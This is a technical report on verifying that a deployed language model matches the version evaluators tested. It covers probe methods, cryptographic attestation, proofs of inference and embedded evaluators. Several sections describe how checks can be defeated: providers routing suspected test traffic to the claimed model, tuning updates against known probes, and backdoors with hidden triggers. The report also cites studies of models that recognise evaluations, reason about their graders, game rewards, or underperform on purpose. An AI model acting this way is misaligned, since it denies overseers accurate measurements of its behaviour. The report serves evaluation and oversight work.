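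DistDNA is much weaker when the true model isn't on its list of known models. With a simple distance threshold meant to accept about 95% of known models, it also accepted 83.5% of unknown ones. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%. So if a provider replaced the tested model with a checkpoint the evaluator had never seen, DistDNA would often match it to a known model.

### Recording probes while the tested version is available

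All five methods need a record of the tested version, made while that version is still available. Border inputs are the most urgent, because the evaluator has to use the tested version itself to find them. The trivial questions are the same for every model, but the evaluator still has to record the tested version's answers.

These records are cheap to collect. Finding five border inputs might take several thousand one-token requests, the 40 trivial questions take 600 to 1,200, and the obscure questions take a few hundred short answers once the evaluator has chosen them. An evaluator could do all this alongside the second set of tests described earlier.

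Log-probability tracking and B3IT would not work as designed on the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because of the restricted settings described earlier. Bruckner excluded models with mandatory reasoning, which both of these have. The obscure questions and DistDNA remain usable. In a test with reasoning requested, DistDNA identified 83.3% of chat services correctly.

The evidence also differs in how much of it comes from closed frontier models:

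| Method | Tests with a known right answer | Evidence from closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Small changes to five open-weight models | Live monitoring of OpenAI and xAI endpoints, with no confirmed changes |
| B3IT | Small changes to nine open-weight models | Little, because live monitoring covered mostly cheap endpoints |
| Trivial questions | Telling apart 165 open and closed models | Yes, but only models that can answer without reasoning |
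| Obscure facts | Substitutions among 16 open and closed models | Yes, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| DistDNA | Telling apart 115 publicly released checkpoints | None in the main test |

The two methods most sensitive to small changes therefore have the least evidence from frontier models. Outsiders can't provide the missing evidence, because they can't make a known change to the weights of a closed model and see whether a probe detects it. A developer could run TinyChange on its own model and publish the smallest change that each method detects.

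## What can the check miss if a provider hides a change?

The checks described so far work best when the provider treats an evaluator like any other customer. They can then detect ordinary updates, faults and careless substitutions. A provider that wants to hide a change could defeat them, for a simple reason:

1. A black-box test sees only the answers that the tester receives.
2. A provider that recognises the tester's requests can answer them with the tested model and use a different model for everyone else.
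3. A black-box test therefore can't establish what other users receive.

*Ventor-QTest* states this limit formally. The provider uses a classifier to separate probes from ordinary traffic, then sends probes to the claimed model and everything else to a substitute. Every answer the evaluator gets comes from the claimed model, so larger samples and better statistics don't help detect the substitute.

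Testers see only the answers they receive, although they can also collect answers from other people. A provider might not be able to recognise testers reliably, or might not risk serving them a different model from the one other users get.

### Can a provider recognise a test?

Published tests are the easiest to recognise, because the provider can read them. According to *Ventor-QTest*, keeping the questions secret only delays recognition, since they may leak or the provider may notice that they recur. Writing new questions for each run stops a provider from preparing the answers, but the provider still sees each question before answering and may recognise its type.

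Many of the cheap probes also look very different from ordinary use, so a provider could recognize them. For example, a probe might send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token in return. If the evaluators had access before the release, the provider already knows who they are and has seen their prompts.

Even without such clues, tests are easy to tell from ordinary use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

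GPT-5.2 was given the whole record, including the answer, while a provider would have to decide whether a request was a test before the model answered it. But the provider would know the account, the time and the customer's earlier requests. It could also tolerate mistaking some ordinary requests for tests, since those customers would get the tested model.

A provider could also hide a change without recognising individual requests. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a concealed update, in which the provider tunes a new version to answer the expected probes as the old one did. Every customer gets the new version, so asking other customers to send the same probes would not reveal the change. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no probe-based method can catch a provider that has optimised against it.

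This conclusion is too strong for probes that the provider didn't expect. *Trust from afar*, a 2026 study of GPT-2, a small, old language model, measured how many queries it takes to detect fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive and backdoored versions. The choice of test prompts mattered more than the kind of modification. For example, one system that switched between models passed tests made of repeated tokens, but a single test with mixed prompts exposed it. An evaluator should therefore use several kinds of probe. However, according to the study, no statistical test can rule out switching during an audit, and it suggests adding a zero-knowledge proof. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to frontier models.

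### What a provider risks

A large developer has much more to lose from exposure than an anonymous reseller, which can close and reopen under another name. The developer could lose customers, and people might doubt its earlier evaluations. To hide a change, it would also have to keep the tested model running beside its replacement, and the employees who knew about the scheme would have to stay silent.

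A provider that hides a change may also face legal consequences. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the EU's AI Act requires risk assessments and continuing audits for models that pose systemic risk. They read California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". When Grok produced sexualised images of minors, a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, in addition to the European Commission's proceedings. But they were responding to visible harm, so the case provides little evidence about whether a regulator would notice a developer giving evaluators a different model.

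Deliberate selective serving therefore seems unlikely when a large developer would save only a little computing power. It is more plausible when a product's approval or a large contract depends on passing the test.

### What text-based tests catch and miss

A provider may not need to recognise testers if the change itself is hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well tests that use only text detect different kinds of substitution:

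| Test | What it can detect | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise each model's style | Different models (about 98% accuracy in earlier work), and larger and smaller models in one series (about 80%) | 8-bit versions of the same model (49% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%) |
| Asking the model what it is | The model's family and developer, if nobody has told it to claim another identity | Its size and numerical precision |
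| The MMD test | 8-bit versions of some large models, when they write all the answers | 8-bit versions of smaller models, and of large models when they write only 20% of the answers |

The style classifiers could not tell 8-bit versions from the originals for any of the four models Cai and colleagues tried, even with 10,000 training examples from each version. A provider can also easily defeat a check that asks the model its name. When a system prompt told three other models that they were Llama, their answers became much less accurate, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt.

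A provider can hide a change from the MMD test by substituting the model for only some of the answers. Gao and colleagues detected an 8-bit Llama-3 70B every time when all the answers came from that model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from 8-bit versions of large Llama models and 80% from the originals, the test did no better than chance.

*Ventor-QTest* distinguishes four ways in which an endpoint can deviate from the claimed model:

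- A persistent deviation shifts the answers all the time, for example because every server uses lower precision.
- An intermittent deviation occurs when most servers are close to the claimed configuration but a few are far from it.
- Substitution replaces the model, and the provider may still return the requested name.
- Adaptive routing sends suspected tests to the claimed model and other requests elsewhere.

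The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, tested DeepSeek's own endpoint and six third-party endpoints that served its models. They sent 600 one-token requests to each and compared the answers with the probabilities from DeepSeek's API. The measured distance was close to 0 for DeepSeek's own endpoint and between 0.12 and 0.57 for the third-party endpoints, all of which failed the test after the Holm correction. One of these was labelled FP8, an 8-bit format, which may innocently explain its deviation.

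To look for intermittent deviations, the researchers collected 20 long answers from each endpoint and measured how far each answer's average surprisal was from the value expected for DeepSeek's model. StreamLake's typical answer was closer to the expected value than any other endpoint's, including DeepSeek's own. But its worst answers were among the furthest away, so an evaluator who collected only one or two answers could easily have missed the problem. Twenty answers are too few to estimate how often such deviations occur.

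The researchers did not demonstrate a way to detect adaptive routing, and they say their method can't guarantee detection if a provider recognises its probes perfectly. The six failures therefore show that those endpoints deviated even when tested, but DeepSeek's pass doesn't rule out adaptive routing.

### The arithmetic of partial substitution

Suppose a provider sends a share s of requests to another model at random. The chance that an evaluator who sends n requests gets at least one substituted answer is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives:

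| Share sent to another model | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation applies to a provider that tries to serve the tested model to evaluators and a changed model to everyone else, but sometimes makes mistakes. If it independently fails to recognise 1% of test requests, an evaluator who sends 299 has a 95% chance of reaching the changed model at least once.

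These numbers are minimums because they assume that the evaluator recognises every substituted answer. If only one in five is recognisable, finding one at a substitution rate of 1% takes 1,497 requests. Some of the tested model's own answers may also look like the substitute's. If 1% of them do, and every substituted answer does, replacing 1% of the answers raises the share that look substituted from 1% to about 2%. Detecting that increase takes about 2,350 answers from each version, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

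Detection depends heavily on how similar the substitute is to the tested model. With 200 requests, API-TAIL's power to detect 10% substitution ranged from 33% to 100% across its four main tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method that also estimates the share of substituted requests, which would help an evaluator judge how many customers a problem affects.

The calculation also assumes that the provider decides independently for each request whether to substitute another model. If it instead sends 10% of accounts to another model, 299 requests from one account have only a 10% chance of reaching that model. The evaluator would need 29 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of reaching it. Similarly, no number of tests run in the afternoon would detect a model that the provider substitutes only at night.

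### Behaviour that depends on rare inputs

Some changes appear only when a request contains a particular phrase or describes a particular situation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear in response to such a trigger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a malicious employee who adds a backdoor to the training data and later removes the evidence. The model passes normal quality checks, and a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't detect the backdoor.

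Sending more requests does little to expose a backdoor, because the evaluator has to find the input that triggers it, not just reach a server running the changed model. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. An ordinary set of test questions probably won't contain it, however often the evaluator repeats them. In *Trust from afar*, a backdoored GPT-2 passed every ordinary set of challenges, but prompts designed with knowledge of the trigger exposed it in one query.

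A failure can also be rare without a secret phrase triggering it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing the failure, and the sample would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. Evaluators can improve their chances by choosing inputs they think are more likely to cause the failure, but only if they have some idea of what to look for.

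### Defences and their costs

Splitting the probes into a public set and a changing private one, as suggested earlier, can also expose a hidden change. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if a provider has adapted its service to the public probes, the answers to those will still match while the answers to the private ones reveal a change. Suppose an unchanged model gives the expected answer to 98% of the probes in each set. If 98% of the answers to 200 public probes later match but only 90% of those to 200 private ones do, the gap is about 3.4 standard errors, which would be hard to explain by chance.

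An evaluator who wants 100 new private probes a week needs 5,200 a year. Recording ten reference answers to each would cost about $5,500 at the earlier price for GPT-6 Astra. The developer usually sees the probes during this recording, so they are secret only from resellers. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can also keep them secret from the developer by collecting the reference answers on their own computers.

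Evaluators can also make their requests look like normal traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest varying the accounts, locations, network addresses and patterns of use. The evaluator then loses any free credits and higher rate limits that came with official access, and should check that the provider's terms allow several accounts. Legitimate differences between accounts and regions, such as Anthropic's restrictions on stored reasoning, also add noise, so the evaluator has to measure them before treating them as evidence of substitution.

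A third defence is to ask real users with established accounts to each send a few probes, at times they choose, and submit the answers. This would make it much harder for a provider to single out the accounts used for the evaluation, and it would cover more of the service than one organisation could. But volunteers may use different settings, make mistakes or submit false answers. If they submit their own conversations instead, they may reveal private information, and the evaluator will have no reference answers from the tested model for those prompts.

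These measures make selective serving harder to maintain, because the provider has to recognise a wider range of requests or give more customers the tested model, but none of them proves that the provider is honest.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently when it detects a test, even if the provider is honest. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests that look like tests and 90% of those that look like they come from real users. An evaluator measures a 99% refusal rate both before release and on the public endpoint. The match is evidence that the model hasn't changed, but the model answers harmful requests from real users ten times as often as it did in either test.

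As described above, GPT-5.2 could recognise tests when the researchers explicitly asked it to classify records, but this doesn't prove that it behaves differently during tests. So Williams and colleagues also used automated monitors to check its reasoning while it worked. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of runs contained explicit reasoning about being in an evaluation, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The monitors also detected metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading the model, in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of tests for reward hacking, where a model games its scoring, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. According to OpenAI, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

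Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. The benchmark measures only the ability to recognise a test, and some of the transcripts of real use may have been misleading. For example, every model judged real transcripts written by Claude models to be less like tests than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

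A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Its answers to questions about boiling points are less likely to change, so a check of the model's identity can remain sound even when how the model behaves in tests is a poor guide to ordinary use.

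Evaluators can reduce this problem by using prompts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a model write a new one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these as tests, almost the same as for real conversations (5.38%). Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use public collections, as *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses. When Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates of how often models misbehaved differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An evaluator could add such prompts to the second set of tests before release, which would also make the later requests look more like ordinary use.

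A test can differ from ordinary use even when its prompts are realistic. OpenAI's simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the system that generated the test answers and the one that served customers.

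## What would prove more than behaviour can?

A provider can defeat behavioural checks by serving the tested model only to testers. To rule this out, outsiders need evidence of what produced an answer, and they can get it only if the provider cooperates. The main methods differ in what they establish and in how much trust they still require:

| Method | What it establishes | Whom outsiders must trust | Main cost | What stays open |
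|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | The provider has settled on one set of weights | Nobody | A short computation | Which weights produce the answers |
| Trusted hardware | Software with a known hash signed the answer | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software | New infrastructure | Anything outside the hashed software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the answer | The design and code of the proof system | Dozens of times the usual computing | Filters and routing |
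| Recomputation (DiFR) | The answers fit the claimed weights and settings | Whoever holds the weights | One more pass over each checked text | Answers nobody checks |
| Signed receipts | The signer gave this answer to this request | The signer | Very little computing | Weights and hidden prompts |
| Embedded evaluators | What people found in systems and records | The evaluators, and the company's records | Staff time and secrecy | Whatever the evaluators can't see |

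### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, takes up about 200 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The hash function SHA-256 turns those weights into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same hash, so a provider that publishes the hash can't later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to.

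A plain hash is less suitable for a secret system prompt because an outsider could guess likely prompts and check each one against the hash. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

Like Replicate's content hashes, a commitment doesn't show which weights produced an answer. It also doesn't show that the evaluator tested the committed weights. To check that, the evaluator could hash the tested weights on the company's computers, or ask during the pre-release test for proof that each answer came from the committed weights. If proofs later show that customers' answers came from the same committed weights, the weights haven't changed since the test.

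### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could run a model inside one and sign its answers. In detail, this could work as follows:

1. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The software then hashes the weights, system prompt and other settings and adds these hashes to the record.
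2. The software creates a pair of keys, a secret one for signing answers and a public one for checking the signatures. The secret key never leaves the protected environment.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key. For this it uses another key, which the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The evaluator checks the chip's signature and compares the measurements with those from the pre-release test.
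5. A customer sends a request with a random number, and the software signs the request, the number and the answer together.
6. The customer checks this signature with the public key from the report. The random number shows that the answer isn't an old recording.

If the provider changes the weights, the prompt or the software, the measurements change too, so the evaluator can notice the change without seeing the weights.

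Ristea and Mavroudis say that attestation also protects against a provider that serves different configurations to different users. This is true only if someone trustworthy has read the measured software. Suppose the software contains two sets of weights and a rule that sends evaluators' accounts to one set and all other accounts to the other. The measurements would be the same before and after the release, and every signature would be valid. A reviewer could find the rule in the source code. With a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program, the reviewer could also confirm that the measured program came from that code.

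Outsiders have to trust the chip maker as well, and the provider has physical possession of the machines, so it has more opportunity to attack the chips than a remote hacker would. Ristea and Mavroudis assume that the provider sets up the system honestly, and they acknowledge that the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation infrastructure. They consider cost the main obstacle, because commercial use would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI.

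### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show outsiders that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs (here, the model's weights) and without requiring them to trust a chip.

Such proofs are practical to check because verifying a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, and each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Calculating the product in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes only 75 million multiplications and will almost certainly expose a wrong C. Proofs of inference use more elaborate checks, which also hide the weights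 and tie them to the provider's commitment.

Producing the proof is the expensive part, but it has become much faster:

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per run of the model |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens |
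| Attestable | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second |

Karvonen and colleagues collected the figures for ZKTorch and zkLLM. The others come from Anthropic's technical report on FlashProve, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The systems ran different models under different conditions, so only large gaps are meaningful. But VerInf and FlashProve used the same model, and FlashProve was more than 5,000 times faster. Attestable reported its own figures and hasn't published its code.

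Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the aim is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proof takes about nine seconds on one H100, a powerful AI chip. That is about 72 times the chip time that ordinary serving software needs for the same text, and the ratio rises to 94 at the heaviest load tested.

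Proving every answer would take too much computation for most services, but customers could ask for proofs of a random sample. If they did so for one answer in 1,000, the proofs would add about 7% to the chip time for processing all the text. A substituted answer should never pass the proof, so the earlier minimum of 299 randomly chosen requests would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes another model on 1% of requests. Proving 299 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 46 minutes, and checking the proofs would take about 85 minutes. Customers would have to choose which answers to have proved after receiving them, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could use the committed model for only those requests.

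FlashProve isn't ready for this. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token, and covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and doesn't sample at random. Most services use floating-point numbers, which cause the rounding differences described earlier. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number version at every token. An honest provider would therefore fail the strict check unless it served the whole-number version, in which case the evaluator would have to test that version too. FlashProve's looser check tolerates some deviations but gives weaker assurance.

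Outsiders still have to trust the proof system's code. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that one slow verifier accepts only statements that its security theorem covers. That guarantee doesn't cover the fast verifier meant for everyday use, though both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and the public code is an unmaintained research project.

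### Recomputing answers with DiFR

Someone who has the weights can check an answer with far less work by recomputing it. DiFR (Divergence-From-Reference) removes the variation from sampling and allows for the variation from rounding.

Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to each token's log probability and choosing the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can generate the same noise. At a temperature of 1, the calculation for three possible tokens might look like this:

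| Token | Probability | Log probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.50 | −1.80 |

The verifier expects B. If the provider returned A, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01 between the totals, but it would hardly ever cause the gap of 1.70 that results from returning C. DiFR caps unusually large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest configurations produce. At other temperatures, the software multiplies the noise by the temperature.

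The verifier can feed the finished answer through the model in one pass, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them one at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. With the same seed, the provider and the verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time. DiFR detected a 4-bit version of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999). A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The researchers consider 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (about 10 to 20 answers of 500 tokens each) enough for most purposes.

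Knowing the seed makes cheating much harder. When Karvonen and colleagues ignored the seed and measured only how probable the answers were, they needed about five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes. A dishonest provider could also defeat this method by adjusting the temperature of a lower-precision model until its answers looked probable enough, but DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the lower precision.

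A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, needs even less text. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer, and the verifier compares that record with its own. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit model. But a provider could generate the text with any model, run it through the claimed one and send the resulting record. A matching record therefore shows that the claimed model processed the text, but doesn't show which model generated it.

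DiFR works on ordinary traffic only if customers can set the seed and the verifier knows exactly how the provider samples. At temperature 0, DiFR needs no seed, so outsiders can already use it to check open-weight models at that setting. However, a provider could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting.

DiFR requires the model's weights, because the verifier uses them to calculate each token's probability. The company behind a closed model could run the check itself to find faults in its servers, but outsiders would again have to trust its report of the result. A credible check of a closed model requires a separate party that can run the weights, such as a government institute or an evaluator working on the company's premises. This party should confirm that its copy of the weights matches the commitment from the pre-release test. It also needs the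 system prompt and the text of the requests it checks, so both the company and its customers must be able to trust it with their data.

### Signed receipts for requests and answers

Another method takes much less computation and records who gave which answer to which request. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt to API responses. The software hashes the customer's request and the complete answer, then signs both hashes together. If the answer arrives in pieces, the software adds each piece's hash to a running chain, so the customer can detect a missing, altered or reordered piece. An intermediary the customer trusts may rewrite a request or an answer, but must add its own signed receipt.

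Signed receipts would be useful against the resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited. If OpenAI signed its responses and customers insisted on its signature, a reseller that answered "GPT-5" requests with GLM-4-9B couldn't produce a valid receipt. A customer can mark the receipt as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error.

Guan acknowledges that the receipt doesn't prove which weights ran or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. If OpenAI itself substituted a model, it could still sign the result. But the receipt would make it hard for OpenAI to deny having given that answer. If a customer later presented the receipt and asked for a zero-knowledge proof of the answer, the provider's failure to produce one would be evidence against it. So far, Guan has built a prototype and tested it on a simulated service.

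### Identical weights with different safeguards

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate classifier blocks 90% of the rest, so the service blocks 99% in the pre-release test. After release, the provider switches off the classifier. Every answer still comes with a valid proof that the committed weights produced it, but the service now answers 10% of harmful requests instead of 1%.

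Routing leaves a similar gap because Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and a proof about Fable 5's weights can't cover those answers. If customers accept that some answers come without a proof, the provider could send more requests to the other model than it did during the test. A hidden system prompt is also part of the model's input, so a verifier who knows only the customer's question can't establish what the model was asked to do.

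The provider would therefore have to commit to the classifiers, prompts, routing rules and sampling settings too, and prove that each request went through them. Trusted hardware is better suited to this than current zero-knowledge proofs, because one report can cover all the software in the protected environment. But a router or classifier on another machine needs its own report. Companies adjust classifiers often, so an outsider would also need a dated list of approved versions and a record of what changed between them.

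### Evaluators inside the company

Some of this information exists only in a company's records. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could check a deployed model by:

- hashing the tested weights, then comparing them with the weights on randomly chosen production servers
- reading the history of changes to prompts, classifiers and routing rules
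- sending requests from ordinary customer accounts and tracing in the server logs which model answered

Complete and genuine logs could expose a provider that gives testers special treatment. They could also explain a mismatch, for example by showing that the answers changed on the day a new classifier came into use. But the evaluator still relies on the company to supply the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, which rise as auditors rely less on the company's word. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest.

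The companies have since started several projects:

| Company | Evaluator | Work and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage |
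| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert safeguards |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data and model architecture remain off limits. METR therefore probably can't replay real customers' requests through the tested weights, but it could use its own requests or those of customers who agree. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

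OpenAI's programme began on 16 November, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on their task. These would help compare the tested and deployed versions. However, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so none is primarily a check of the public API. Apollo Research had argued for this emphasis in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before release.

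Critics say OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make its assessments deeper. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) calls the assessors credible but says the terms don't meet the September pledge.

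Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the public model had a different router from the tested one, Apollo might need the logs to confirm this before reporting it. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

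Readers also have to consider whether an evaluator is independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work. These ties give Accenture a reason to avoid offending the company it examines, though they don't make its findings wrong.

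### Re-running tests on an attested system

Even complete attestation would leave some reasons to repeat behavioural tests. If a model searches the web, its answers can change because the web has changed, even if the provider's system is the same. Attestation can also miss faults. In 2025, one fault at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. Each of those servers could have produced a valid report of its own configuration while customers got worse answers.

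Behavioural tests also provide a separate check on the proofs. If an endpoint's signatures were all valid but its answers to hundreds of obscure factual questions suddenly changed, the evaluator would have good reason to look for a stolen key or a bug in the verifier.

The tests are most useful when the attested configuration changes. A new measurement shows that something is different, but not whether the difference matters. If a provider updated its serving software every week, an evaluator would see 52 new measurements a year and couldn't repeat the full evaluation for each. A short set of tests could show which updates affected the model's behaviour, and the evaluator could repeat the full evaluation only for those. Between updates, the evaluator could test less often, which would reduce false alarms.

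## What follows from a match or a mismatch?

A check can miss a very important change and flag one that doesn't matter. For example, log-probability tracking may flag a move to a new type of GPU even if the move doesn't make the model's answers worse or less safe.

A model can become more dangerous in one category while its total score barely changes. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, 50 in each of 20 categories, and the model refuses 960. After an update, it answers 10 of the 50 requests about nerve agents, all of which it used to refuse. In the other categories, 40 results change by chance, 20 in each direction. The total falls by one point, to 95%. Of the 50 changed results, 30 are new answers and 20 are new refusals. A split at least that uneven happens about 20% of the time by chance, so the evaluator would probably dismiss it. Mathematics and programming scores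 would not change at all. But all ten changes in the nerve agent category went the same way, which would happen about 0.2% of the time by chance, or at most 4% after a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the evaluator still has to find out what changed and which earlier findings it affects.

### Handling an alarm

When a later test fails to reproduce an earlier result, Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the original claim may have been wrong, the method may differ, or the system may have changed. An evaluator can separate these explanations in six steps:

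1. Repeat the test with new answers at a different time of day.
2. Run the same test on a control model that hasn't changed.
3. Repeat it from another account and another region.
4. Work out which layer of the system changed.
5. Ask the provider.
6. Re-run the safety tests whose results might no longer hold.

If the outputs that suggest a mismatch include something dangerous, such as instructions for a nerve agent, the evaluator should tell the provider immediately and do the remaining steps afterwards.

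The best control is an open-weight model that the evaluator runs on their own computer with fixed software. If its results shift along with the deployed model's, the cause is probably the evaluator's harness or scorer. Another snapshot from the same provider can serve as a second control. If both of the provider's models shift on the same day, a change to shared serving software is more likely than new weights for one of them.

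Results can differ between accounts and regions because providers often release changes gradually or apply different rules to different customers. If only one account shows a change, the evaluator may have found a trial that affects a small share of users. Two or three accounts are too few to show that everybody gets the same model.

For the fourth step, Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it. From outside, the evaluator can only look for clues:

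| What the evaluator sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many answers to obscure factual questions change | A different model |
| More requests end with a classifier's stop reason | A new or stricter classifier |
| Written refusals change, but factual answers don't | A new system prompt or further training |
| The API counts more input tokens for the same prompt | A longer hidden prompt or a new tokenizer |
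| Log probabilities shift slightly and nothing else does | New hardware or software, or a very small update to the weights |

None of these clues is conclusive. For example, further training can change written refusals and factual answers at the same time, and some providers may not count hidden prompts as input.

The evaluator should give the provider the times and identifiers of the affected requests and ask which components changed between two dates. If the evaluator asks only whether "the model" changed, the provider may answer that the weights are the same, even if a new classifier caused the problem. The evaluator shouldn't wait for a reply before starting the last step, because the provider may never explain the change, as happened in the log-probability study.

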